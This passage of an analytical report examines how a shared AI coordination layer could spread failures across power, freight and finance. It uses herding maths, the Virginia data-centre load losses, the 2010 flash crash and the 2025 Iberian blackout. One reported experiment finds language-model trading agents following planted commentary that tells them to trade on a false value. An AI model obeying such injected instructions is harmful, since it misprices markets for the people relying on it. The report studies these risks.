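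A cap on the layer's total authority works at any speed. In the larger network above, a layer that can add at most 8 units of demand cannot push the load past 88, so it cannot cause a collapse while the network has at least 88 percent of its lines. Below that level, operators would have to lower the cap or stop the layer from adding demand. They could still let it cut demand, which a damaged grid needs.

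## Many automated agents reacting to one signal

Commands that are each correct can do damage together. If electricity becomes cheap at midnight, a home battery's controller is right to start charging, and no local limit would reject its command. But if 100,000 controllers respond to the same price in the same second, and each battery draws 5 kilowatts, demand jumps by 500 megawatts.

Herding occurs when many automated agents react to one signal. It can happen without a fault or a dependency link, so a model that only follows failures from node to node does not capture it.

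### From weak correlation to large swings

Suppose N loads each vary around their average with standard deviation s. Any two of them have correlation r, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances, plus a covariance of rs² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

N s² + N(N − 1)r s² = N s²[1 + (N − 1)r].

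If 10,000 homes each draw 5 kilowatts half the time and nothing otherwise, their total averages 25 megawatts, and s is 2.5 kilowatts. The table compares them with a million such homes.

| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation, 10,000 homes | As a share of average load, 10,000 homes | As a share of average load, 1 million homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 kW | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.5 MW | 10% | 10% |
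| 0.1 | 7.9 MW | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 25 MW | 100% | 100% |

A larger group of independent homes is steadier relative to its size, because the homes' variations mostly cancel. If the homes are even weakly correlated, adding more soon stops helping. The 10,000 homes form about 100 million ordered pairs, so a correlation of only 0.0001 between homes doubles the variance of their total.

A mild common influence is enough to produce r = 0.1. Suppose a price gives every home the same chance of drawing power, either 34 or 66 percent with equal probability, and the homes otherwise act independently. Total demand is then usually close to 17 or 33 megawatts and rarely close to 25.

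### When the response comes late

The price may itself depend on what the homes do. Suppose it rises when demand exceeds a target, and homes respond by cutting back. Let x be the excess demand, g the strength of the response (the share of the excess that homes remove per minute) and d the delay before they respond. Then

dx/dt = −g x(t − d).

A disturbance dies away only if g × d is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly that value, demand swings above and below the target indefinitely, and each full swing takes four times the delay. Because the homes respond a quarter of a cycle late, they are cutting demand fastest when it reaches the target, and they push it too low.

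The table shows the result for a delay of five minutes.

| Response per minute (g) | g × d | What happens to a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | Demand returns to the target without overshooting |
| 0.2 | 1 | Each swing is about a fifth the size of the last |
| 0.31 | 1.57 | Swings continue at the same size, one every 20 minutes |
| 0.4 | 2 | Each swing is almost twice the size of the last |

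In practice, swings stop growing once every home is fully on or fully off, but by then they may be large.

The response grows stronger with the number of homes. If 10,000 homes produce a g of 0.2, then 20,000 produce 0.4, so a scheme can work well as a pilot and become unstable when it expands. Faster controllers help only if they shorten the total delay, which includes the age of the price data. If an AI agent acts within milliseconds on a price that is five minutes old, the total delay is still about five minutes.

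### A market that amplifies small price changes

Large peaks can occur even if demand has no effect on the price. Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, simulated a million consumers with flexible tasks such as washing or heating. Each has a highest acceptable price between 0 and 1, while the market price varies randomly around 1. In each time step:

1. All consumers see the same price.
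2. Those who find it acceptable buy one unit of electricity. They now need it less, so their highest acceptable price drops to a random lower value.
3. Each of the others has a small chance, one in 1,000 in the main example, of needing electricity more. In that case their highest acceptable price rises to a random higher value.

On average, 979 consumers bought in each step. If they had acted independently, the number would nearly always have stayed between about 850 and 1,100. In the simulation, it sometimes exceeded 100 times the average, which means about a tenth of all consumers bought at once. These peaks form because more and more consumers become willing to buy at a moderately low price as they wait through a run of ordinary prices, and then they all buy when the first low price appears.

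The strategy worked well for each consumer, who paid 0.65 on average in a market with an average price of 1. Prices were below 0.5 only 0.14 percent of the time, but consumers made 16 percent of all purchases at those prices. The peaks also appeared with other kinds of price series, including one taken from the Dow Jones share index.

Krause and colleagues call this a toy model. It leaves out demand that can't wait, and including that demand would make the peaks smaller relative to the total. In a real market, a rush of buyers would also raise the price and deter some of them. That would help only if the new price reached them in time, so delay would still be a problem.

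### Data centres that left the grid together

A clear recent example of herding involves simple protective rules in data centres. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), automatic controls tried to restore the line three times from each end, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

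Many data centres count such dips and, typically after three in one minute, switch to backup power until staff reconnect them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at once. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, from 60 data centres according to Data Center Dynamics, and most of it did not return for hours.

Two sensible rules that nobody had tested together caused these customers' disconnection. The line's protection worked properly, and no utility equipment disconnected them. If the line had waited just over a minute before its second round of attempts, with the later intervals unchanged, a data centre with the typical settings would not have counted three dips.

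The grid coped easily in 2024, but later losses have been larger. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, reports another loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025, though NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts left the grid after a fault on another 230-kilovolt line, PJM's largest such transfer so far.

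*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account of the 2026 event and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. In Dominion's timeline, customers left the grid in two waves, the first totaling about 2,970 megawatts. With less power flowing, grid voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave about a minute later. The first wave was herding and the second was a cascade, in which each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of another 0.37. Demand in Dominion's area fell by 22 percent. Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, compared with 60.047 in 2024, and customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

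PJM's committee chair said the data centres were disconnecting too early. NERC is drafting mandatory standards for large computing sites and must submit the first by the end of 2026. According to Wharton, the first standards will cover connection requirements and the data that grid planners need for their models. A standard for the minimum ability to stay connected through voltage dips should follow in 2027.

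If a coordination layer ran in these data centres, its computers might switch to backup power in the same second as their neighbours. The layer would then have to manage a sudden surplus of electricity while running on its own batteries and generators.

### Solar panels with one threshold

In Germany, a technical standard synchronized the agents. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) explains that small generators had to disconnect if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, slightly above the normal 50. This was reasonable when there were few of them. But solar capacity grew until about 9,000 megawatts would have shut down abruptly in unfavourable conditions, according to the German economics ministry (BMWi) in *Grid-related ancillary services*.

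Suppose a surplus of 2,000 megawatts pushes the frequency to 50.2 hertz. The right response is to remove 2,000 megawatts of generation. If every panel disconnects, the grid has a shortage of 7,000 megawatts, and the frequency falls. According to NS Energy, some other small generators had a second threshold and also disconnected below 49.5 hertz. Reaching that threshold would have made the shortage worse.

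Germany introduced new rules for new solar systems in 2011 and then had to retrofit older ones, about 400,000 of them according to NS Energy. According to pv magazine (2014), the work fell behind schedule because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. The studies describe the danger of a mass shutdown, not one that happened, but the case shows how hard it can be to correct a shared setting once it is in hundreds of thousands of devices.

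### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses the same afternoon. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a brief loss of nearly $1 trillion in market value and describes the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules of thumb acting in unison.

US regulators traced much of the fall to a program selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts. It was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster.

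Such a loop grows when each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one other. If each contract sold changes hands k more times within a minute, it adds 1 + k trades to the volume, and the program responds by selling another 0.09 × (1 + k) contracts. This passes 1, the critical branching factor, when k is just over 10. Actual trading was more complicated because traders also withdrew as prices fell. A five-second halt in futures trading interrupted the loop, and prices then began to recover.

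### Do language models herd?

In February 2025, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify market volatility (Treasury & Risk, 2025). Seven months later, an experiment by Federal Reserve staff suggested the opposite.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models. The traders decide whether to buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. In one version, the price fully reflects the earlier trades, so it always pays to follow one's own signal. In the other, the price lags behind those trades, so copying the majority can be profitable.

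The table includes a breakdown of the human decisions from Hansen and Lee's 2026 presentation of the same study.

| Share of all decisions | Humans, price keeps up | AI, price keeps up | Humans, price lags | AI, price lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Trade the same way whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Same way whatever the signal, and with the majority | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

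Only the last row describes herding in the strict sense. The models never herded in these tests, but the professionals rarely did either.

The models avoided herding partly because they reasoned badly. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. A model considered only the accuracy of its signal and valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. The correct values, which account for the earlier trades, were 96 and 83, so the model should have bought either way. After being told when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions. Firms would probably tune their trading agents for profit, so the 47 percent figure may be closer to practice.

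When red stood for good news and green for bad, the reverse of the usual convention, the four models together got a quarter of their decisions backwards. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got every decision wrong. A market full of its copies would have moved in the wrong direction even if no trader imitated another.

Ross and colleagues tested what happens when all the agents read the same information. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain, and correlated what remained between models. More capable models were more alike in this remaining behaviour. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, although there were only 21 pairs. Averaging over more models could cut the variance by only about half, so the average of any number of them would be no steadier than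 that of about two independent models.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an even stronger case, in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. This corresponds to an r of about 0.68 in the variance formula.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As more language models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. In a second test, every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Depending on the model, 42 to 68 percent of orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100 percent when the commentary was mixed.

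The comments also instructed agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measures whether agents follow instructions. Each condition had only three runs. Still, the test shows that the same agents can steady a market or disrupt it, depending on whether the information they share is correct.

### Why the experiments disagree

The two groups define acting alike differently. Hansen and Lee define herding as ignoring private information to follow the market, and they explicitly exclude the risk that many traders use the same model. Their traders receive separate signals, so one that trusts its own signal acts differently from its neighbours about as often as their signals differ.

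Trusting their own information protected the Federal Reserve's AI traders from imitation, but it would not protect them from a false report that they all read. In the test with false commentary, this behaviour has the opposite effect because everyone has the same information. Suppose 100 traders each follow a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The majority is almost never wrong if their errors are independent, but if all 100 receive the same signal, they are all wrong 30 percent of the time.

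Using several models can reduce the problem, but not reliably. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets of 15 agents running small open models. After one company announced a new share issue, agents in all-Mistral markets placed only buy orders, and agents in all-Qwen markets placed only sell orders. In markets with five Mistral, five Qwen and five Llama agents, trading was entirely one-sided in only 4 of 30 runs.

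But the wording of the news changed which agents traded. When a layoff announcement included an explanation, Mistral agents placed orders at 75 percent of their opportunities, up from 14 percent, and their share of all orders rose from 18 to 57 percent. Across the 30 runs, total orders went from 54 net sales to 55 net purchases. One model can therefore dominate trading in a market that uses three. The experiment barely let prices move, so it can't show whether a crash would follow.

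The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) treats such simulations as a way to generate hypotheses about markets. On that reading, the experiments suggest that language models may imitate one another less than people do but still act alike when they have the same information. A coordination layer that sends the same forecast to all its agents would create that condition.

### One signal in power, freight and finance

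A shared signal can make different sectors move together too. Suppose agents in power, freight and finance each make a large, sudden move on 1 percent of days. If they act independently, all three do so on the same day once in a million days, or about once every 2,700 years.

Now suppose that all these moves are responses to one weather service, which issues a severe warning on 2 percent of days. Each sector reacts to half of the warnings, independently of the others, so it still moves on 1 percent of days and its own records look no different. But all three now move together on 0.02 × 0.5³ = 0.25 percent of days, or about once in 400 days, even though nothing has passed from one sector to another.

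Agents' reactions do the most harm when they compete for the same resource. Before a hot evening, controllers in office buildings might cool the rooms early, freight depots might charge their electric lorries early, and trading agents might buy electricity for the afternoon. All are trying to avoid the evening peak, but together they could create a new one at three o'clock. The traders' purchases would also raise the afternoon price, which the other agents might treat as a second signal.

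Using different AI models would only partly solve this problem. Ross and colleagues divide the behaviour that remains after agents respond to true value into three parts: one shared by agents that run the same type of model, one shared by all agents because of their common environment, and one specific to each agent. If these account for 30, 20 and 50 percent of the variance, agents with the same type of model have a correlation of 0.5, and agents with different types have a correlation of 0.2. Giving each of the 10,000 homes a different type of model would then reduce the standard deviation from 17.7 megawatts to 11.2. Removing the shared signal as well would reduce it to 250 kilowatts.

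None of the cases above shows herding across several sectors. The arithmetic shows how it could happen, but the correlation between the sectors' responses is unknown.

### Random delays and varied thresholds

A random delay is the simplest remedy because it needs no communication. Suppose 10,000 homes each have a one-hour task that draws 5 kilowatts, and electricity becomes cheap at midnight. If they all start at once, demand jumps by 50 megawatts. If each waits a random time of up to one hour, demand rises gradually but still reaches 50 megawatts at one o'clock. With waits of up to four hours, it levels off at about 12.5 megawatts, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 megawatts.

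In a feedback loop, however, random waits add to the delay and can make the loop unstable. With the earlier delay of five minutes, the price scheme was stable up to a response of 0.31 per minute. If each home adds a random wait of up to ten minutes, the limit falls to 0.17. Random delays therefore suit single events, such as the start of a cheap tariff, better than continuous control.

Varied thresholds can avoid this problem. If Germany's 9,000 megawatts of solar power disconnected at thresholds spread evenly from 50.2 to 50.7 hertz, each rise of 0.01 hertz would remove 180 megawatts. A surplus of 2,000 megawatts would be gone by about 50.31 hertz, and the other 7,000 megawatts would stay connected. Clean Energy Wire reports that solar systems now switch off in stages, and that inverters that gradually reduce their output have helped stabilize the grid in some cases.

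The consumers in Krause and colleagues' simulated market also had different thresholds, but they still produced enormous peaks because their purchases had no effect on the price. A sharp fall in price could therefore cross thousands of thresholds in one step. When some solar panels disconnect, by contrast, the frequency stops rising and the others don't need to disconnect. Varied thresholds work best when each agent's action quickly weakens the signal for the rest.

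### A coordinator that assigns turns

A shared controller can prevent herding and keep demand steadier than independent agents would. Suppose it lets exactly 5,000 of the 10,000 homes draw power at any time and rotates them. The total is then always 25 megawatts, without the 250-kilowatt variation of independent homes. In the variance formula, r is −1/(N − 1), or about −0.0001, because each home that is on makes the others slightly less likely to be on.

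The benefit depends on how many homes take part. If 4,000 homes stay outside the scheme and still respond to prices with a correlation of 0.1, their combined load alone has a standard deviation of 3.2 megawatts. The coordinator could offset this by adjusting the other 6,000, but only if it receives data on the total load in time. Two rival coordinators could make things worse if each shifted all its homes' demand to the same cheap hour.

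The homes also depend on the coordinator to stagger their start times. If it stops sending instructions and every home returns to the same price rule, all 10,000 may start at once. A random delay stored in each home would prevent this. The delay would not help if the coordinator wrongly ordered all the homes to start immediately, so a separate limit on their total demand would still be needed.

Turn-taking is harder to arrange in finance because competing traders can't freely agree on who sells first. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies collusion, even without communication, as the leading concern about trading agents that learn. Trading halts, like the one in 2010, require no such agreement and give people time to check a false signal. If nobody has corrected the signal when trading resumes, agents may all repeat the same order.

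A coordinator would be too slow to decide which data centres disconnect during a dip of 50 milliseconds. It could instead assign settings in advance, so that some sites disconnected after three dips and others after five, provided their equipment could withstand the extra dips. It could also control how they reconnect. NERC warns that large loads can cause new problems if they reconnect in an uncontrolled way. Reconnecting 3,800 megawatts in 19 groups of 200 megawatts, one group per minute, would take less than 20 minutes, and operators could stop if the frequency began to fall.

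## Removing the barriers that confined cascades to one infrastructure

If the grid operator's software misreads a voltage dip, a port keeps loading ships because its control room receives no data from the grid's. Separate control rooms confine many failures to one infrastructure this way, even where nobody designed them to. Thapa and colleagues argue that infrastructure security has long relied on assumptions that include segmented networks and human-paced decisions, and that frontier AI challenges both.

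### Five barriers between control rooms

| Barrier | What it stops | What a shared layer does to it |
|---|---|---|
| No data path between sectors | Bad data and harmful commands | Removes it by design |
| Different vendors | One flaw in several sectors | Removes it if the sectors share a model |
| Different operating speeds | Brief disturbances | Removes it if the layer updates every sector together |
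| Human approval | Visible mistakes | Can keep it, but tends to weaken it |
| Ability to run by hand | A stoppage when the controller fails | Can keep it, but tends to weaken it |

The layer needs data from all four sectors to coordinate them, so the first barrier must be at least partly removed. A link that carries measurements out of a control room but no commands back in would keep the barrier in one direction, but staff would have to enter the layer's advice themselves.

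Differences in speed between infrastructures are a less obvious barrier. A freight company that plans its routes once a day ignores a ten-minute spike in electricity prices. A coordination layer that recalculates everything each minute might reroute electric lorries because of the spike, then send them back when it ends. Designers could let the layer revise freight plans only at fixed hours, but the company would then respond more slowly to a real emergency.

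Human approval can remain a formal requirement but no longer be an effective check. If the layer proposes one command a minute in each of the four sectors and one person reviews them all, that person has 15 seconds for each command. If nearly every command is sound, the reviewer may stop checking. Thapa and colleagues list this tendency, called automation bias, among the ways people lose effective authority over a system.

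Staff lose manual skill even if the manual controls stay in place. A staff that used to handle 20 disturbances a year may handle only one, probably the hardest, after the layer takes over the other 19. With five shifts, each shift would then handle a disturbance about once every five years. Drills with the layer switched off can maintain the skill, but staff must work without the layer's help during them.

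### A branching model with a hub

A small model shows how much these barriers could matter. It has five networks: the four infrastructures of the reference case and the coordination layer, which acts as a hub. Each failure causes an average of 0.8 more in the same network. Each infrastructure failure also causes an average of e failures in the hub, and each hub failure causes an average of e failures in every infrastructure. When all the barriers are intact, e is 0.

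Let x be the average size of a cascade that starts in an infrastructure and h the average size of one that starts in the hub, counting failures everywhere. Then

x = 1 + 0.8x + eh

h = 1 + 0.8h + 4ex.

Solving for x gives x = 5(1 + 5e)/(1 − 100e²).

The overall branching factor is 0.8 + 2e. If one round has one failure in each infrastructure and two in the hub, the next has 0.8 + 2e failures in each infrastructure and 1.6 + 4e in the hub, so every count is multiplied by 0.8 + 2e.

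| e | Overall factor | Average cascade | Where it started | Hub | Each other infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.09 | 0.98 | 38 | 10.3 | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | No finite average | | | |

At e = 0.05, the infrastructure where the cascade began has 5.4 failures instead of 5, so its owner has little reason to worry. At e = 0.09, each of the other three infrastructures has more failures than a cascade starting there would have caused before the layer existed.

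The same cross-links do far less harm in sectors with more slack. If the internal factor were 0.5 everywhere, the average cascade would grow only from 2 failures to 2.7 at e = 0.09, and it would stay finite until e reached 0.25. With an internal factor of 0.9, the average would grow from 10 failures to 14 at e = 0.02 and become infinite once e reached 0.05.

Stress in one sector can also use up the margin of all the others. With e = 0.08 and internal factors of 0.8, the average cascade is about 19 failures. If a heat wave raises the grid's internal factor to 0.95 and the other factors don't change, each network by itself would still be below the critical value of 1, but the overall factor would rise slightly above it.

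An approval step lowers e in one direction, from the hub to the infrastructures. If reviewers catch half of the hub's harmful commands, the average cascade at e = 0.09 falls from 38 failures to 12. If they grow careless and catch only a tenth, the average rises to 27. Splitting the hub into parts that don't disable one another helps more. This reduces the hub's internal factor to 0 and the average cascade to 6.5 failures, even without reviewers. If backup power and spare data links also stop the infrastructures from disabling the hub, cascades that start in an infrastructure average 5 failures again.

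All these rates are invented, and operators would struggle to measure the real ones. They would expect 100 infrastructure failures to cause five hub failures if e were 0.05 and nine if it were 0.09. But even if e were 0.05, chance would produce nine or more hub failures about 7 percent of the time.

### Arguments that AI spreads failures

Recent reviews give reasons to expect e to be above zero, but they rest on argument and examples. Thapa and colleagues call their method a structured qualitative synthesis. In their hypothetical case of the corrupted grid assistant, other tools and automated workflows reuse the assistant's false information, which delays containment and adds stress to neighbouring systems.

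Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, divide an AI system into 11 layers, from hardware to the coordination of agents, and describe how faults move between them. In one example, voltage spikes corrupt devices in substations, so the AI controllers miss signs that the grid is unstable. A power failure could spread to the shared AI coordination layer in this way, but the example is an illustration and can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

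Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) cover a wider range of sectors in a German assessment, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that AI built into infrastructure can spread harm across sectors through feedback. They focus on environmental damage, draw on a narrative literature review and six interviews, and describe quantification as uncertain.

The three works make cross-links plausible, but they can't show whether e would be closer to 0.01 or 0.1. In the model, the average cascade grows only from 5 failures to 5.3 when e is 0.01, but has no limit when e is 0.1.

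### Minutes for people, seconds for the cascade

A branching factor doesn't measure how fast a cascade spreads. If a single network has a factor of 1.1 and each round of failures takes a minute, the cascade averages about 19 failures by the time staff who need ten minutes to understand the problem and act can respond. If software passes failures on faster, so that a round takes ten seconds, the average in those ten minutes is about 3,300. An automatic device that acted one minute into this faster cascade would act after an average of only about nine failures.

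Operators have had very different amounts of time to respond in past blackouts. They had 24 minutes before the second Swiss line to Italy failed in 2003, and nine minutes in Texas in 2021. In Spain on 28 April 2025, 24 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the separation of the Iberian grid from France.

Wang, Montanari and Motter (2026), in *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate*, compare the older kind of cascade to dominoes and the newer kind to an avalanche. An overloaded line may take minutes to overheat, which gives operators a chance to relieve it, but protective devices that respond to voltage or frequency can act almost at once. In 2025, a disturbance from southwestern Spain reached the French border, more than 700 kilometres away, in under four seconds.

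Even the official definition of an incident is suited to slower events. The European classification counts a high-voltage violation only after 30 seconds, but voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds. The passage of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) therefore lists no such violation in Spain, although high voltage drove the cascade.

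### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The official account comes from a panel of 49 grid and regulatory experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators that replaced UCTE. The panel found a combination of causes, with poor voltage control at the centre, and did not blame an AI system.

Power plants can lower the voltage nearby by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electricity flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields in lines and equipment. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so they did less to hold the voltage down when they produced less. Operators had just damped two oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports, which had raised the voltage further.

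ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence:

1. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and absorbed less reactive power. The voltage rose.
2. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it.
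3. At 12:33:16, plants near Badajoz that supplied 727 megawatts disconnected. Another 928 megawatts followed in several regions over the next two seconds.
4. At 12:33:19, the Iberian grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
5. By 12:33:21, relays had opened all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. The direct-current link to France stopped three seconds later.

Each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the others. The Granada transformer alone had been absorbing 165 megavolt-amperes of reactive power, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025).

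Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power. But staff had to switch them by hand, and only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. The manual step, which might have stopped a harmful command, here prevented a useful one. The panel recommends automatic switching, which a simple local device can do without a shared layer.

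Automatic protection failed too, because engineers had designed it for a different kind of cascade. Relays disconnected customers as planned when the frequency fell. That helps when generation is short, but disconnecting customers can also raise the voltage, which was already too high.

Software could predict some cascading relay trips. Albustami and Taha's method calculates how each possible event would change the voltage at every relevant relay, and which relays would trip next. In their simulations, including one on a grid of 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' reaction time. However, the method requires the relay settings, and the panel found that operators had little information about small generators.

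### What separation saved and what it cost

When two grids fall out of step, the currents between them surge, and relays open the connecting lines without approval from a control room. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance apart from brief disruption in a small area of southwest France, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

Opening the lines was only part of what contained the disturbance. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, frequency swings exceeded 1 hertz in Spain but were much smaller across the border while the lines were still connected. The French grid had six times the inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed. Deviations of about 0.1 hertz reached Riga, more than 2,500 kilometres away, before the lines opened.

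Digital Substation reports that Spain lost all 25,638 megawatts of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 megawatts. Power Magazine reports that Portugal was without power for up to 12 hours and parts of Spain for up to 16. Wang and colleagues cite at least eight deaths from disrupted medical care and an estimated loss of €1.6 billion.

Most of that harm came from the cascade, which was well under way when the lines opened. Separation removed the continental grid's support when it was most needed. The direct-current link made matters worse for three more seconds. Operators had set it to carry a fixed amount of power to help damp the earlier oscillations, and ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) shows it still exporting from Spain until 12:33:24.

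Researchers disagree about how much a stiffer grid would have helped. Wang and colleagues found that ten more lines near the French border would have strongly reduced the frequency swings. They also calculated that four times as much inertia in Iberia would have slowed the disturbance to 36 percent of its speed, so it would have reached the border in about 11 seconds instead of four, still too fast for people to respond. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with Europe.

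Portugal's blackout better shows the danger of missing barriers. None of its generators had disconnected by 12:33:18, yet it lost all its power within seconds because its grid stayed connected to Spain's. Toulouse School of Economics' *A Look Back at the Iberian Peninsula Blackout on April 28, 2025* describes cutting off parts of a grid as a way to limit such spread, and suggests that the available measures may have been late or inadequate. Disconnecting earlier might not have saved Portugal, because it would have lost its imports from Spain. Those were scheduled at 2,000 megawatts, according to S&P Global, about a third of Portuguese demand, and Italy's grid collapsed in 2003 after losing a quarter of its supply.

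A grid that separates from its neighbours does not always black out. Iberia also split from the continent on 24 July 2021, for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but the grid suffered no major damage, according to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. The peninsula's grid kept running on its own that time, but in 2025 its generators were already disconnecting in a chain reaction when the lines to the continent opened.

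Within hours, the same lines to France and Morocco helped to restore the Spanish grid. Several Spanish regions failed to restart from their own power stations and had to wait for electricity from neighbouring areas. Voice communications failed at some local grid companies and power stations. The panel wants both to have at least 24 hours of communications that work without the public network, and realistic restart tests every three years. Without such tests, operators lose skills they need only once in a decade, with or without AI.

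### An equivalent for a coordination layer

Each infrastructure under a shared layer could have a device like those relays, which would cut off the layer's commands and switch to local control. It would have to act without waiting for approval, since a harmful sequence of commands might finish within seconds.

Deciding when to disconnect is harder for a port or bank than for a power line. A grid relay can directly measure whether two grids have fallen out of step, but ports and banks have no equivalent single measurement. A device at a port could compare the layer's commands with local measurements, or react when commands change unusually fast, but a real storm also makes them change fast. Disconnecting too readily would deprive the port of coordination when it most needs it, while waiting for certainty may let the failure spread to the port, as it did to Portugal.

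Cutting the data path also does not remove physical dependence. The blackout stopped trains and traffic signals and disrupted telecommunications across much of the peninsula, and digital traffic fell by 83 percent. Those services failed because they lacked electricity, and separate control rooms would not have kept them running.

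## Setting the benefits against the added risk in one calculation

A coordination layer could prevent many ordinary failures but also add a small risk that all four infrastructures fail at once. A simple calculation for the reference case compares the two effects. Its inputs are illustrative, so it is more useful for finding what the answer depends on than for deciding whether to build a layer.

### Two break-even points

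Suppose that without the layer, each of the four infrastructures fails severely with probability 0.04 a year, independently of the others, and each failure causes a loss of 1. The expected loss is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 a year. The layer halves the failure probability to 0.02 but adds a probability h that all four fail together, at a loss of J. The expected loss becomes

0.08 + hJ,

which is below 0.16 if h is less than 0.08/J.

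If a joint failure does no more damage than four separate ones, J is 4 and the break-even h is 0.02, or one joint failure in 50 years. But J could be much larger, because each sector relies on the others to recover. Crews repairing a power line need fuel deliveries and working phones. If each infrastructure took ten times as long to restore while the other three were down, and losses grew in proportion, J would be 40 and the break-even h would be 0.002, or one joint failure in 500 years.

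The layer starts to make joint failure more likely at a far lower value of h, 2.4 in a million. Without the layer, the probability that all four infrastructures fail in the same year by coincidence is 0.04⁴, or 2.56 in a million. With the layer, that probability falls to 0.02⁴, or 0.16 in a million, but h is added to it.

Between these break-even points, the layer reduces the expected annual loss but makes joint failure, the worst outcome, more frequent. With h = 0.001 and J = 40, the expected loss falls by a quarter, from 0.16 to 0.12, while joint failure goes from once in about 390,000 years to once in 1,000 years.

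Banks face a similar conflict, according to *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank that spreads its investments is less likely to fail, but if many banks spread theirs in similar ways, one shock can hit them all.

### Changing the inputs

This calculation assumes that each of the four infrastructures fails independently with probability p, which the layer reduces by a fraction c. The layer also adds a probability h that all four fail together, causing J times the loss of a single failure. The layer lowers the expected loss when h is below 4pc/J, but it makes joint failure more likely when h is above p⁴[1 − (1 − c)⁴].

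| Assumptions | Expected loss falls if h is below (J = 4) | Expected loss falls if h is below (J = 40) | Joint failure is more likely if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.04, layer halves it | 0.02 | 0.002 | 2.4 in a million |
| p = 0.04, layer cuts it by 10% | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.9 in a million |
| p = 0.01, layer halves it | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.009 in a million |
| p = 0.1, layer halves it | 0.05 | 0.005 | 94 in a million |
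| As in the first row, plus an existing joint failure once in 1,000 years, which the layer also halves | 0.0205 | 0.0025 | 502 in a million |

The safer the infrastructures already are, the less a layer can gain and the lower h has to be.

The last row drops the least realistic assumption, that the four infrastructures fail independently. If they already fail together once in 1,000 years for some other reason, and the layer halves that risk too, the layer can cause a joint failure almost once in 2,000 years without making such failures more common overall. The figure of 2.4 in a million is therefore so low mainly because the calculation behind it assumes independence.

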